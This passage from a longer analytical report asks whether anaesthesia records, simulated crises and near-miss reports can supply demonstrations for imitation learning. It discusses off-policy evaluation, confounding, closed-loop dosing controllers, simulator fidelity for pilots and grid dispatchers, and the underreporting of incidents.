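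Adiyeke and colleagues report that their policy had a higher estimated value than the anaesthetists' decisions, random doses or no drugs at all. Kidney injury was also least common among patients whose doses were close to those the policy recommended. They conclude that the policy could reduce kidney injury and needs testing on patients.

### Judging a new policy from old records

Researchers tested both systems only on records of past operations, and neither guided anyone's treatment. The claimed benefits come from off-policy evaluation, which uses records of what other people did to estimate how a new policy would perform. *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2018) shows how easily these estimates go wrong.

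A common method, importance sampling, gives more weight to records in which clinicians happened to do what the new policy would have done. For a record with T decisions, the weight is

w = [π_new(a₁|s₁) / π_old(a₁|s₁)] × … × [π_new(a_T|s_T) / π_old(a_T|s_T)]

where π_old is the probability that clinicians would give the recorded dose in that situation, and π_new is the probability that the new policy would. If R is the final score of each record, the estimated value of the new policy is Σ wR / Σ w. (The basic version divides by the number of records instead, which is less stable.)

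Suppose the new policy always picks one dose, and clinicians pick the same one 90% of the time at each of 50 steps. A single mismatch gives a record zero weight. If the steps are independent, the chance of a complete match is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. Out of 10,000 records, only about 52 would count, each with a weight of about 194. Even if none of those 52 patients came to harm, the true rate of harm could be as high as 5.6% at 95% confidence. For a three-hour operation with a decision every minute, the chance of a complete match drops to about six in a billion.

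Researchers can measure this loss with the effective sample size:

(Σ w)² / Σ w²

The effective size equals the number of records if all the weights are equal. Three records with weights of 10, 1 and 1 have an effective size of only 1.4, because the record with weight 10 largely determines the result.

Gottesman and colleagues tested a learned policy for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, on 3,855 intensive-care patients. On average, only 25 of them had a weight above zero, and their stays were unusually short, averaging 3.7 four-hour periods compared with 13 for all patients. A policy that always made the clinicians' most common choice matched more patients, but still only 167. In one comparison, never giving fluids or vasopressors appeared to be the best policy, but the only patients who matched it were those whose doctors had thought they needed neither.

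Test operations in the Florida study lasted about 16 periods on average. At 69% agreement per period, roughly 0.3% of operations would match completely, or around 40 out of 15,835, without accounting for fluids. The real number could be higher because agreement probably clusters in uneventful operations, but those are the least informative about treating low pressure. Adiyeke and colleagues compressed the weights to keep a few operations from dominating the estimate. This makes the estimate more stable, but it can also pull it towards the average result of the anaesthetists' own decisions. They give no effective sample size in the main text.

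*Reinforcement learning model for optimizing dexmedetomidine dosing to prevent delirium* (Lee, Chung and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that chooses doses of a sedative for intensive-care patients every six hours. Its score depends on whether the patient develops delirium, a state of acute confusion. The paper reports an effective sample size of 3.33 for 2,531 admissions to a Seoul hospital, and 8.00 out of 274 for a second data set from Salzburg.

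Lee and colleagues also used fitted Q-evaluation, which trains another network to predict the total score the new policy would earn. It uses every record, not just complete matches, but its predictions are guesses wherever the new policy departs from what clinicians did. The table shows the average scores from both methods.

| | AI policy | Clinicians |
|---|---|---|
| **Seoul, fitted Q-evaluation** | 0.390 | −0.051 |
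| **Seoul, importance sampling** | −0.475 | 0.283 |
| **Salzburg, fitted Q-evaluation** | 0.186 | −0.436 |
| **Salzburg, importance sampling** | 0.923 | −0.251 |

In Seoul, the two methods disagree about whether the AI is better than the clinicians. The importance-sampling estimate for the AI is nearly worthless, with a 95% confidence interval from −3.2 to 1.2. Fitted Q-evaluation is also doubtful, because its estimate for the clinicians fits poorly with how their patients fared. Of the admissions, 1,721 were free of delirium and 810 were not. Counting these as +1 and −1 gives an average of 0.36, or somewhat less after the usual discount for later results. This fits the importance-sampling estimate of 0.283 but not the fitted Q-evaluation estimate of −0.051. If fitted Q-evaluation underrated the clinicians by about 0.3, the AI's apparent lead of 0.44 is weak evidence that it is better. Lee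 and colleagues call for larger evaluations before any study on patients.

The estimate of 73.1 for Cai and colleagues' system also came from fitted Q-evaluation, and they acknowledge that nobody has established how well such estimates match results in real patients.

Off-policy evaluation works better when outcomes soon follow the decisions being evaluated. If a policy matches the anaesthetist's choice 90% of the time at each step, it matches every choice in 59% of five-step stretches. Researchers could therefore use minute-by-minute records to check how a policy affects blood pressure over the next five minutes. Kidney injury three days later depends on the whole operation, so almost every record would be excluded because the anaesthetist's choices differed from the policy's at some point.

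Some researchers ask experts instead. *A distributional reinforcement learning model for optimal glucose control after cardiac surgery* (Desman, Hong and colleagues, 2025) compared its system's insulin doses for 20 patients with the doses that two senior endocrinologists would have given in hindsight. The system's doses were closer to the endocrinologists' than the treating clinicians' doses were. Two other specialists, who did not know which doses came from the system, rated its doses at least as safe as the clinicians'. These results show that experts find the doses reasonable, but not what would have happened to patients who received them.

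### Sicker patients get more drug

Even a huge sample would not remove confounding, which arises when something affects both the treatment and the result. Suppose 1,000 patients have surgery and 200 of them bleed heavily. Anaesthetists give a vasopressor to 180 of those 200 but to only 80 of the other 800. Suppose the drug cuts the risk of kidney injury from 40% to 32% in patients who bleed heavily and from 5% to 4% in the rest. About 23% of treated patients will then have kidney injury, compared with 6% of untreated patients, so the drug will appear to make injury almost four times as likely even though it lowers the risk in both groups.

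Researchers can correct for this by comparing bleeding patients only with each other, if the record shows who was bleeding. If it doesn't, they can't detect the mistake, however much data they have. Gottesman and colleagues point out that researchers can never verify from statistics alone that a record includes every such factor, so they have to ask clinicians what they based their decisions on.

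The sepsis policy, for example, tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Nearly all such patients in the records had received aggressive treatment and many had died, so minimal treatment, which doctors had hardly ever tried, looked better. Similarly, in the sedation study, clinicians gave about 50% more of the sedative to patients who developed delirium than to those who didn't, perhaps because agitated patients need more sedation. The AI recommended lower doses for both groups. That might be good advice, or the AI might have mistaken a response to agitation for a cause of delirium.

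Confounding also explains why patients often seem to do best when their treatment happened to match the AI's advice, as in the Florida study. Gottesman and colleagues plotted deaths against the gap between the actual and recommended doses, and found that deaths were lowest where the gap was zero. The curve had the same shape for a policy that chose doses at random and for one that never treated anyone. Healthier patients receive small doses, so a policy that recommends little or nothing will match the care of patients who were going to do well anyway.

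The scoring rule can also introduce confounding. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (Rhee, 2026) describes policies trained to choose clot-preventing drugs for 44,894 stroke patients, with a score based mainly on disability three months later. One policy appeared to beat the doctors by 0.0101, a small but statistically significant gain (p = 0.0002). The gain also passed a standard test of whether an unmeasured factor could explain it. But disability after a stroke depends largely on how severe the stroke was. When Rhee scored only the part of each outcome that the patient's initial condition did not predict, the gain fell to 0.0025 and was no longer distinguishable from zero (p = 0.29).

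Adiyeke and colleagues scored kidney injury directly, without subtracting the risk each patient had before surgery. The two inputs that most influenced their system were the patient's other illnesses and age, which an anaesthetist can't change. Rhee's check would be a natural next step.

Plain behavioural cloning avoids part of this problem because it never estimates a drug's effect, so it cannot wrongly conclude that a drug is harmful. It still performs worse when the record omits which patients were bleeding. Gottesman and colleagues recommend staying close to what clinicians already do and using AI to find the best of the decisions they made. The further a policy departs from the anaesthetists' practice in pursuit of better results, the less evidence their records provide about whether it is safe.

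### Controllers built from drug models

Engineers have also automated anaesthetic dosing with closed-loop controllers, which do not need to learn from anaesthetists' past doses, and have tested them on patients. A controller measures the patient's state, compares it with a target that the anaesthetist has chosen, and adjusts the infusion.

Many of these controllers rely on a model of how the body handles the drug. Schamberg, Badgeley and Brown (2020), in *Controlling Level of Unconsciousness by Titrating Propofol with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe a typical one. Its first part divides the body into three compartments and calculates how propofol moves between them, given the patient's age, height and weight. The second part calculates how much reaches the brain. The third converts the concentration in the brain, x, into a level of unconsciousness between 0 and 1:

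x^γ / (C^γ + x^γ)

C is the concentration that produces a level of 0.5, and γ sets how sharply the effect rises. With C = 2.5 and γ = 5, a concentration of 2 gives a level of 0.25 and a concentration of 3 gives 0.71, so small differences in dose matter a great deal. Patients also differ, and the researchers varied C from 2 to 6 in their simulations.

A standard controller sets the infusion using the current distance from the target, the accumulated distance and how fast the distance is changing. Schamberg and colleagues instead trained a network by reinforcement learning on thousands of simulated patients, where mistakes could not harm anyone. In simulation only, its typical error was 1.7%, compared with 3.4% for a standard controller.

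In trials on real patients, automatic controllers have generally kept anaesthesia closer to the target than anaesthetists. Medical Dialogues' *Would You Trust a Computer to Deliver Your Anesthesia?* summarises a 2026 meta-analysis by Felippe and colleagues, in which controllers increased time at the right depth by 17.6% and reduced time spent too deep by 17.2%. Their patients also came off the breathing tube sooner. In *Anesthesia Management via an Automated Control System for Propofol, Remifentanil, and Rocuronium* (2023), a controller managed three drugs at once and kept anaesthesia adequate 87% of the time, compared with 65% for anaesthetists.

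Results for blood pressure are similar. Alvarado-Sánchez, Abril-Calderón and colleagues (2026), in *Closed-loop vasopressor systems for hemodynamic control in perioperative and critical care settings*, combined randomised trials of controllers that adjust vasopressors. Across five trials with 176 patients, controllers increased the share of time in the target pressure range by 34 percentage points and reduced the share at low pressure by 18 points. Major complications did not clearly differ, but the trials were far too small to detect a difference. The data were compatible with anything from 85% fewer complications to more than three times as many.

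Staying on target is also only a stand-in for what patients care about, and a controller can hold a target steadily without anyone knowing whether it is the best one. Eichhorn (2026), in *Closed-loop systems for automated hypnotic drug delivery during general anaesthesia*, notes that overly deep anaesthesia may contribute to delirium after surgery. But according to WashU's *Multicenter clinical study supports safety of deep general anesthesia*, monitoring patients' brain activity and reducing the anaesthetic accordingly did not prevent delirium. *Personalised blood pressure management during major noncardiac surgery and postoperative neurocognitive disorders* describes a trial in 328 patients in which a personal pressure target reduced neither delirium nor delayed mental recovery compared with the usual minimum of 65 mmHg.

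Systems that learn doses from records have much less evidence behind them. Zarei and Torgerson (2025), in *A Systematic Literature Review of Precision Anesthesia Through Machine Learning*, found that most studies of machine-learned dosing and monitoring used old records or simulations, and few tested them on patients during treatment. Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Deep learning guided propofol ketamine dosing and inflammation trajectories in elderly burns*, also used old records. They predicted from 614 past episodes that their policy would raise time at the target pressure from 62% to 72%.

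### Which anaesthesia tasks could supply demonstrations?

| | Maintenance dosing | Blood pressure treatment | Failed airway |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Skill** | Met, though controllers hold a target better | Met for common causes | Hard to establish |
| **Record** | Partly met | Not met: causes are missing | Not met |
| **Coverage** | Good for routine surgery | Good for mild falls, poor for sudden ones | Not met |
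| **Safe production** | Met | Met | Met only for failures that happen anyway |
| **Transfer** | Good with dose limits and an anaesthetist present | Only as advice | Not met |

Maintenance dosing means keeping a patient at a steady depth of anaesthesia during an operation. Hospitals have plenty of recordings, changes are usually gradual, and an anaesthetist in the room can correct a poor dose. A policy trained to copy anaesthetists could safely suggest doses if its inputs included a measure of depth, but there is little reason to build one. As with balancing the Swiss grid, engineers can write down the target and measure the result, and existing controllers would probably hold the target better than a faithful copy would.

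When a controller sets the infusion rate, the anaesthetist's remaining skill is choosing the target and knowing when to change it. Controllers could make this skill easier to learn from records, because the anaesthetist has to enter each new target as a number. A log of those changes, with a short reason for each, would demonstrate human judgement better than a log of infusion rates.

Treating low blood pressure is harder because the right treatment depends on the cause. If the anaesthesia is too deep, the patient needs less of it. A bleeding patient needs fluid or blood, and one with a severe allergic reaction needs adrenaline. Sometimes the surgeon is pressing on a large vein and just needs to stop. The pressure reading may be the same in all four cases. A learned policy or closed-loop controller that gives a vasopressor whenever pressure is low could restore the pressure while the patient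 keeps bleeding.

Hospitals could improve these records cheaply by having the anaesthetist select the suspected cause on a screen once the patient is stable. For common causes, the records could then support a system that suggests treatments for an anaesthetist to approve. They would still cover sudden, severe falls poorly. The Florida researchers excluded patients who died within 24 hours of surgery, which removed some of the worst emergencies from their data.

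An airway fails when the anaesthetist can neither place a breathing tube nor get enough oxygen into the patient by other means, such as a mask. The last resort is to cut an opening in the front of the neck. The record may show the oxygen level falling and the drugs given, but not what the anaesthetist saw in the throat, how the mask fitted or what the team tried first. Averaging can hide even the fall in oxygen, because three minutes at 60% and twelve at 99% average 91%.

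Coverage is just as poor. If an airway failed once in 10,000 operations, a data set as large as the Florida one would contain about five cases, too few to tell skill from luck. Written accounts would not make up for this, because staff don't report every incident. This is one reason to study anaesthetists in simulated crises instead. The rescue also requires repositioning the head, sealing a mask and making a cut, and a policy trained to set infusion rates can do none of these.

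## Can simulators supply demonstrations of emergencies?

If an emergency occurs in a fraction p of operations, a data set of n operations should contain about n × p emergencies. The chance that it contains none is (1 − p)ⁿ, or about exp(−np) when p is small. *Impact of Critical Event Checklists on Anaesthetist Performance in Simulated Operating Theatre Emergencies* (Siddiqui, Ng and colleagues, 2019) cites a rate of 1.4 anaesthesia-related cardiac arrests per 10,000 children, excluding heart patients. At that rate, a hospital's records of 10,000 children's anaesthetics should contain 1.4 arrests on average, with a 25% chance of containing none.

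A data set would need about 21,400 records to have a 95% chance of including at least one arrest. With 50,000 records, about the size of the Florida data set, it would contain about seven on average. If researchers set aside 30% of the records for testing, that leaves about five arrests for training and two for testing. Arrests also have different causes, which need different treatment. If a cause accounts for one arrest in ten, there is about an even chance that 50,000 records include no example of it.

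An anaesthetist who treats 500 children a year would see such an arrest about once in 14 years, so most of the recorded responses would come from people without practice at handling one.

An instructor with a simulator can stage a cardiac arrest at any time without putting a patient at risk. In *Integration of simulation-based education in anaesthesiology specialist training*, Savoldelli, Burlacu and colleagues (2023) asked an international panel which crises every trainee should rehearse this way. All 23 who answered named the difficult airway, and 21 named anaphylaxis, a severe allergic reaction. The panel designed a programme of 30 simulator days per trainee over five years, although in 43% of their countries trainees got fewer than ten. If a country trained 200 anaesthetists a year on that plan, and each led one crisis per simulator day, it would produce 6,000 recordings a year. Collecting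 6,000 paediatric arrests from logs would take about 43 million anaesthetics.

Simulators therefore let people produce demonstrations safely and could greatly improve coverage. It is less clear that what people do in simulators is worth copying.

### Four staged crises

*Simulation-Based Evaluation Among Board-Certified Anesthesiologists Managing Adverse Events* (Greenberg and Weinger, 2017) summarises a study of 263 fully qualified anaesthetists at eight simulation centres. The participants were already attending refresher courses and volunteered to let researchers film them. Each managed a 20-minute crisis with a mannequin as the patient and trained actors as the surgeon and nurses. A second anaesthetist waited outside and came in when called, or after 12 minutes if not called.

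The four scripted crises were poisoning by a local anaesthetic, hidden bleeding during keyhole surgery, malignant hyperthermia (a dangerous overheating reaction to anaesthetic drugs), and an unstable heart rhythm followed by a heart attack. Before the sessions, a panel of experts agreed on 72 critical steps, 16 to 20 for each crisis. Trained anaesthetists then watched the videos, ticked off the steps and rated each performance.

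The typical participant completed 81% of the steps. In 46% of the 284 usable sessions, the team missed at least four. About a quarter of participants received low overall ratings. Some steps were much more common than others:

| Crisis | Step | Sessions in which someone took it |
|---|---|---|
| **Hidden bleeding** | Give a drug to raise blood pressure | 100% |
| | Ask the surgeon to open the abdomen | 73% |
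| | Start a blood transfusion | 42% |
| **Local anaesthetic poisoning** | Give the antidote | 94% |
| | Adjust the resuscitation drugs to suit the poisoning | 7% |
| **Malignant hyperthermia** | Give at least one vial of the antidote, dantrolene | 77% |
| **Unstable heart rhythm** | Shock the heart back into rhythm | 82% |

Participants commonly persisted with a first treatment that wasn't working, failed to raise concerns with colleagues, or departed from guidelines. Those who called for help did better than those who didn't. In about a third of the sessions where the first anaesthetist's performance was unsatisfactory, raters judged the pair satisfactory after a second anaesthetist arrived. Calling for help may also be a sign of good judgement, so the second anaesthetist's contribution may not explain the whole difference. Younger anaesthetists scored higher, but previous simulator experience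 made no detectable difference.

The step counts probably overstate the participants' skill. Raters gave credit if anyone on the team took a step at any point, and the actors sometimes prompted it. For example, if nobody had shocked the patient's heart after 12 minutes, the actor playing the surgeon asked why not. A network trained on such a recording could learn to wait for the surgeon's question, much as the driving network learned to wait for the dashboard light. Anyone who uses these sessions as training data should mark and exclude the prompted actions. They should also keep the sound, because the actors gave information that the mannequin could not, such as that the patient felt warm.

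### Rating people and rating recordings

Recording only the best anaesthetists would improve the data, but one or two simulated crises are not enough to identify them. In *Reliability of simulation-based assessment for practicing physicians*, Sinz, Banerjee and colleagues (2021) studied 18 of the participants who took charge of a second crisis. The correlation between a doctor's scores in the two crises was only about 0.2, though with so few doctors the data are compatible with anything from about −0.3 to 0.6.

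Sinz and colleagues then estimated how many crises a fair rating would need. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between people:

P / (P + S/k + R/m + E/(k × m))

Here k is the number of scenarios and m the number of raters. P measures how much people differ overall, S how much a person's relative standing changes from one scenario to another, R how much raters disagree about people, and E everything else. For teamwork and behaviour in one pair of crises, the estimates were P = 1.10, S = 2.14, R = 0.42 and E = 0.81. With these values, one scenario with two raters has a reliability of 0.29. An unlimited number of raters would raise it only to 0.34, because they would all be watching the same crisis. Twenty scenarios with two raters give a reliability of 0.76 for this pair of crises, but only 0.56 for the other pair. Sinz and colleagues concluded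 that it would take more than 20 scenarios to reach 0.7, the usual minimum for an assessment. At 20 minutes per scenario, that is almost seven hours of simulation per doctor.

Engineers collecting training data, though, can choose recordings instead of doctors. Two raters watching the same session agreed far better, with correlations of 0.57 for technical skill and 0.69 for behaviour, similar to the agreement between instructors who graded air traffic exercises. A doctor who handles bleeding well may handle poisoning badly, so a reputation or certificate is a poor basis for choosing recordings. Someone has to judge each recording and check the skill condition separately for each type of crisis.

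### Average, best or composite

If a network trained on every session, good and bad, takes each step as often as people did, it will give dantrolene in about 77% of malignant hyperthermia cases. If a crisis has 18 steps and the network takes each with a probability of 81%, independently of the others, it will complete all 18 only about 2% of the time.

The network could instead always do what most teams did. It would then reliably give dantrolene, but it would never start a transfusion for hidden bleeding, because fewer than half the teams did. Copying the majority works only if mistakes are scattered enough that most teams get each step right. The table shows that this is true for only some steps.

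A session that is good overall can still omit a critical step, so copying only the best sessions can also copy their omissions. Raters judged 46 of the 81 poisoning sessions satisfactory, but someone adjusted the resuscitation drugs in only six of the 81. At least 40 of the satisfactory sessions therefore lacked a step that the experts considered critical. Selection also leaves only 46 to 57 satisfactory sessions per crisis, too few for the formula from Foster and colleagues to give a useful limit. And it discards sessions that the second anaesthetist rescued after a bad start, although a copied policy that makes small errors will need those recoveries. It would be better to divide the recordings into segments and remove only the mistakes, so that the recoveries remain.

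A third option is to splice the best parts of many sessions into one record that contains all the critical steps. However, steps often cannot be moved between sessions, because a patient who has had a large dose of adrenaline is in a different state from one who has had a small dose. A spliced record could show blood pressure responding to a drug that nobody gave. It is also not a demonstration, since nobody took those steps in that situation.

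The remedy is to record a skilled anaesthetist carrying out the edited plan in the simulator, including some runs that start from another person's mistake. This assumes that the experts who wrote the plan were right. Every medical guideline relies on the same assumption, so this seems the best choice for a crisis with an agreed treatment.

But if experts can write down the steps, a checklist may cover much of the task without any learning. Siddiqui and colleagues tested checklists with 25 senior trainees in 78 simulated children's emergencies. They randomly chose which sessions had a binder of checklists in view, but this had little effect on whether trainees used one (20% of sessions with the binder and 16% without). On a six-point scale, where 4 was the standard for a new consultant, trainees who used a checklist scored 3.0 on average and the others 2.4. The difference only just reached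 statistical significance (p = 0.048), and because trainees decided for themselves whether to use a checklist, those who did may already have been coping better.

The trainees used a checklist in 45% of the sessions where the relevant one covered a specific diagnosis, such as malignant hyperthermia, but in only 2% of those where it covered a general problem, such as low oxygen. Written steps help most once someone knows what is wrong, so recordings of people diagnosing the problem would add more to a checklist than recordings of people following it.

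### Dispatcher training simulators

Logs from a well-run grid contain few emergencies, even when the risk of one is growing. ReliabilityFirst's *CMEP Monthly Update Letter July 2026* (2026) reports that the North American grid ran reliably in 2025, but that new risks are reducing the margin for error. Dispatchers have rehearsed emergencies on simulators since the late 1970s. Bose, Podmore and Spanel (2023) describe the three parts of these simulators: a model of the power system, a copy or imitation of the control room's screens, and a desk from which an instructor can start failures, pause the exercise and rewind it. One series of exercises in the American Southwest trained over 250 people in five weeks.

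To stage a cascade, the instructor uses the same kind of what-if software as dispatchers to look for a series of failures that will spread unless someone acts within 30 minutes or less. The purpose of the trainee's actions is therefore much clearer than in RTE's archive. The result is also easy to score, because the software shows whether the trainee brought the grid back within its limits in time.

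The simulator can record the state of the grid, the displays each dispatcher opened and the control actions they took. Bose and colleagues suggest using machine learning on these data to work out which cues dispatchers noticed and how they reasoned. They wanted to assess dispatchers, but the same recordings could train a policy. Anyone training a policy this way would need to add the phone calls, which may run over a separate system.

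Grid rules ensure that many such exercises take place. NERC writes reliability rules for the North American grid, and its standard *Operations Personnel Training* requires some companies to give their dispatchers emergency training with a simulator or other technology that reproduces how the grid behaves. The requirement covers companies that control equipment whose limits guard against regional collapse, or that have protection systems or operating guides for breaches of those limits. These companies must also verify, at least once, that each dispatcher can do every reliability task assigned to them.

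The standard sets no minimum number of hours. An earlier version required 32 hours of emergency training a year, but NERC argued that a fixed minimum ignored differences between companies, and regulators approved its removal in FERC's *Order Approving Reliability Standard* (2014). NERC's separate certificates for dispatchers each require 30 hours of simulation training, which can include tabletop exercises without a simulator. European rules also provide for simulator training, including joint exercises, but each grid company certifies its own staff.

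A North American company can show that training took place by keeping the names, course titles and dates. It must keep evidence of compliance for three years or for the time since its last audit, whichever is longer, but it doesn't have to keep a recording of what anyone did. If companies also stored the simulator's data, they could collect emergency demonstrations from exercises they already run.

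Restoring power after a blackout may be the easiest task to stage, even though it has the poorest logs. According to Bose and colleagues, it is the simplest exercise to build for a large team. The instructor blacks out the simulated grid, marks some equipment as broken and lets everyone work through their plans. A spreading failure is harder to stage because it begins in one area and leaves many participants with nothing to do. The simulator must also calculate believable power flows for states of the grid that nobody has studied.

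### Expected and unexpected emergencies

Nobody can easily check whether people act in a simulator as they would at work, because real emergencies are rare. Sinz and colleagues thought their participants' performances were probably a fair reflection of real behaviour, but said they could not be certain. The anaesthetists were away from their own hospitals and colleagues, and they knew the course would include a crisis. But some of their failures, such as delayed transfusion, also occur in real operations.

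Aviation provides more evidence about the effect of surprise. In *An Evaluation of Several Stall Models for Commercial Transport Training*, Schroeder, Bürki-Cohen and colleagues briefed 45 airline pilots on how to recover from a stall. In a stall, the wings lose lift because they meet the air at too steep an angle, and the main recovery step is to push the nose down until the warning stops. The pilots then flew what they thought was a familiarisation approach to an airport in Washington, and the researchers stalled the aircraft with a 74-knot tailwind that built up over five seconds. All the pilots agreed that the stall surprised them. Fewer than a quarter strictly followed the procedure, and fewer than half kept pushing the nose down until the warning stopped.

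EASA, Europe's aviation safety regulator, likewise warns that startled pilots can discard well-learned procedures and do the first thing that comes to mind. Landman (2018) calls skills from predictable training "brittle" because they carry over well to similar tests but may fail in a new emergency. The way an exercise begins can also matter. Landman (2023) compared two groups of 20 pilots. In training, one group brought on each stall themselves, while the other had to react at once to a situation already under way. In a later surprise test, the first group felt more time pressure and pushed the nose down less firmly. The type of surprise may matter too. *Test pilot and airline pilot differences in facing unexpected events* (Zheng, Lu and colleagues, 2023) concluded that uncertain changes in the surroundings could cause more pressure and workload than a system failure.

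This is a serious problem for anyone using simulators to predict how people will perform, but it is less serious for imitation, because a machine does not need to copy the effects of fright. A pilot who expects the stall and follows the correct recovery procedure demonstrates what to do better than one who is startled. But that recording has no example of noticing the stall, since the pilot was waiting for it. Engineers could use announced exercises to collect actions and unannounced ones to collect examples of people recognising trouble. Matching people's performance in announced exercises would not show that the system is as safe as people at work.

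Grid companies could test more directly whether dispatchers act the same way in simulators as in real emergencies. Many of their simulators can load a real event captured from the control room. A company could replay a past disturbance to dispatchers who know nothing about it, and compare their actions with the logged actions of the colleagues who handled it.

### When the simulator leaves out the physics

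People who train in a simulator learn to control the simulator, which may behave differently from the real system. *Rebuilding Stall Defenses* (AeroSafety World, 2010) reports that for years airline stall training was often a scripted exercise in which pilots tried to hold their altitude. This can be dangerous in a real stall, because the pilot has to give up altitude to regain lift. Aviation Week's *The Crosscheck* links such training to the 2009 crash of Colgan Air Flight 3407 at Buffalo, in which the captain pulled the nose up instead of lowering it. A policy trained on demonstrations that earned good marks in the old exercise would also have learned to prioritize holding altitude. AeroSafety World (2011) also reports pilots using recovery techniques that worked in the simulator but would not have worked in the aircraft.

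In a stall, a real aircraft can roll to one side, but the standard simulator model that Schroeder and colleagues examined mostly moved the nose up and down. They compared it with models that added the roll. Nine test pilots rated the models on 13 statements, and the only significant difference concerned the roll. Airline pilots' performance varied widely, but many of the averages for groups trained on different models did not differ significantly. Missing physics therefore matters most when the correct action depends on it. For example, a pilot who has never had to counter a roll cannot demonstrate how to do it.

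Most dispatcher simulators also simplify the grid, usually by recalculating it once a second and assuming that all the generators in a connected area turn at the same frequency. Bose and colleagues consider this realistic for the dispatcher, whose screens update only every few seconds. But in such a model one region's generators cannot swing against another's, so the simulator could not record anyone damping those swings with actions that also raised the voltage, as operators did before the Iberian blackout.

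Many simulators now offer faster models, with steps of about ten milliseconds, but these require much more data about the equipment. The need for them is growing because solar parks, wind farms and batteries connect through electronic inverters. *Grid-Forming and Grid-Following Inverters* describes how inverter controls have caused sustained voltage and power swings on real grids, and Hoke (2025), in *Inverter-Based Resources*, lists even more detailed simulation among the needs of grids with many inverters. Before using a recorded exercise, engineers should replay the dispatcher's actions in the fast model and check that the result is the same. If it differs, the recording shows a solution to a problem that exists only in the simulator.

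### Too many emergencies

Sessions like these have the opposite fault from logs, because every one contains a crisis. Suppose a pattern of readings appears in 90% of children's cardiac arrests and in 1% of ordinary anaesthetics. In recordings of only staged arrests, the pattern always accompanies an arrest, and the right response is always to treat it. In a million real anaesthetics, the pattern would appear in 126 of the 140 arrests and in about 10,000 children whose hearts had not stopped. When a policy trained only in the simulator acted on the pattern, it would be wrong about 99% of the time, and resuscitation drugs can harm a healthy child.

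Engineers can correct for this by combining sources. Registries give the rate of arrests, and ordinary hospital records are plentiful enough to show how often the pattern is a false alarm. Only the 90% figure would have to come from simulators. It is the hardest to trust, because a mannequin's readings are scripted and may differ from a real patient's during an arrest.

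## Can near-miss reports serve as demonstrations?

A near-miss report describes a real emergency, unlike a simulator recording. An early Transportation Research Board paper on aviation reporting argued that people whose incidents did not end in accidents can explain how they solved the problem, which is close to what an imitation learner needs. However, people write these reports from memory, and many incidents go unreported.

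### What a report contains

Suppose an anaesthetist reports that a patient was hard to ventilate through a mask. The oxygen level fell to about 70%, a larger mask did not help, and a colleague came and placed a breathing tube. An engineer could get three actions and one approximate oxygen reading from this account, but no times. The engineer could not tell how long the anaesthetist kept trying the mask before calling for help, and when to call may have been the most important decision.

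Standard forms do not turn near-miss reports into demonstrations. *The Anesthesia Incident Reporting System (AIRS)* (Guffey, 2023) describes a US national database whose form has sections for patient details, a description of the event, lessons learned and whether the reporter thought the event was preventable. In aviation, specialists add codes to each account. A sample record from NASA's reporting system, about an aircraft that left the runway, gives the pilot's 3,575 hours of experience and has codes for workload and poor communication within the crew. The codes help people find similar reports, but none is an action that a machine could copy.

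| A demonstration needs | A near-miss report usually has | Where the rest may be |
|---|---|---|
| **The situation at each moment** | A few remembered readings | Monitor, radar or grid recordings |
| **Each action and its time** | The main actions, roughly in order | Infusion pump, radio or switching logs |
| **What the person noticed** | Often, in the narrative | Voice recordings, in part |
| **The reason for each action** | Often, in the narrative | Nowhere, unless someone asks |
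| **The outcome** | Yes | Hospital or accident records |
| **Evidence of competence** | Job and experience at most | Expert review |

Near-miss reports can give the reasons for people's actions, which dispatcher logs, radar archives and anaesthesia charts lack. *Case for Confidential Incident Reporting*, a paper on NASA's system, describes reports as complementary to statistical and monitoring data. A report alone is therefore not a demonstration, but a report and a recording of the same event could together make one.

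### One report from 101 incidents

*Critical airway-related incidents and near misses in anaesthesia* (Pedersen, Nabecker and colleagues, 2024) measured how much one hospital's reporting system missed. For two months, researchers at Bern University Hospital looked for every airway problem by giving staff electronic questionnaires, asking about each case in the operating theatres, and searching the anaesthesia records. They found at least one problem, which could be as minor as a cut lip, in 566 of 3,668 procedures.

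Two researchers then rated each problem by the department's definition of a critical incident, an unwanted or unexpected event that could have harmed the patient if nobody had intervened. They counted 101 critical incidents, or 2.8% of procedures, and staff had reported one of them.

The researchers interviewed 21 of the 74 anaesthetists and nurses responsible for the airway in those cases, and stopped when further interviews added nothing new. The 21 had been involved in 42 of the incidents. Most trusted the system to keep reports anonymous, but some said that colleagues always find out who was involved in a serious case. One described being approached about a report the day after filing it. Many wanted more feedback. They recalled teaching sessions once or twice a year, and one said the usual conclusion was to be more careful.

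Some staff also left events unreported because they did not know where to find the form or had no time to log in and complete it after work. Senior doctors sometimes told a trainee to file the report and never checked that it was done. Some interviewees may also have wanted to avoid reliving a stressful event.

The reason for not reporting that matters most for imitation learning is that some staff saw nothing to report. One explained that nobody had made a mistake and the case had simply been complex. A hard case that an anaesthetist handles without a mistake is an ideal demonstration, but this interviewee didn't report it because it went well.

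Bern is only one hospital, and what counts as critical is partly a matter of opinion. With one report from 101 incidents, the true reporting rate could be as high as about 5%. But an audit of 12 Australian and New Zealand hospitals by Endlich, Beckmann and colleagues also suggests that staff report few incidents. In six months, staff submitted 111 reports of airway incidents among 131,233 patients. If critical incidents were as common there as in Bern, about 3,600 would have occurred, and staff would have reported 3% of them. This comparison is rough because the two studies may have counted different things.

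### Which incidents go missing

Anaesthetists in Australia and New Zealand have sent more than 13,000 reports to a shared database called webAIRS. According to ANZCA (2026), the anaesthetists' college for the two countries, an incident is reported only if someone recognises it as an incident, considers it worth reporting, and has the time, energy and confidence to write it up. Clinicians often judge near misses not worth reporting because they see them as successful recoveries. Lapses in thinking and problems caused by fatigue also tend to go unreported, while dramatic events may be more likely to be reported.

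The evidence on whether staff report serious harm is mixed. Interviewees in Bern said that staff were unlikely to report a case that had harmed a patient, partly because a court might obtain the report. *Clinical factors associated with the non-utilization of an anaesthesia incident reporting system* (Haller, Courvoisier and colleagues, 2011) found the opposite at a Melbourne hospital, where each patient's electronic record included a reporting form with a box for "no incident". Staff left the whole form blank for 15% of 46,207 patients. The odds of a blank form were 71% higher when a senior anaesthetist worked without a trainee and 15% higher in emergencies, but 35% lower after severe complications that carried a high risk of a lawsuit.

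A "no incident" box lets researchers distinguish an operation that someone considered uneventful from one that nobody wrote up, which they cannot do in a purely voluntary system. Staff could still tick the box wrongly, and a blank form does not prove that an incident occurred.

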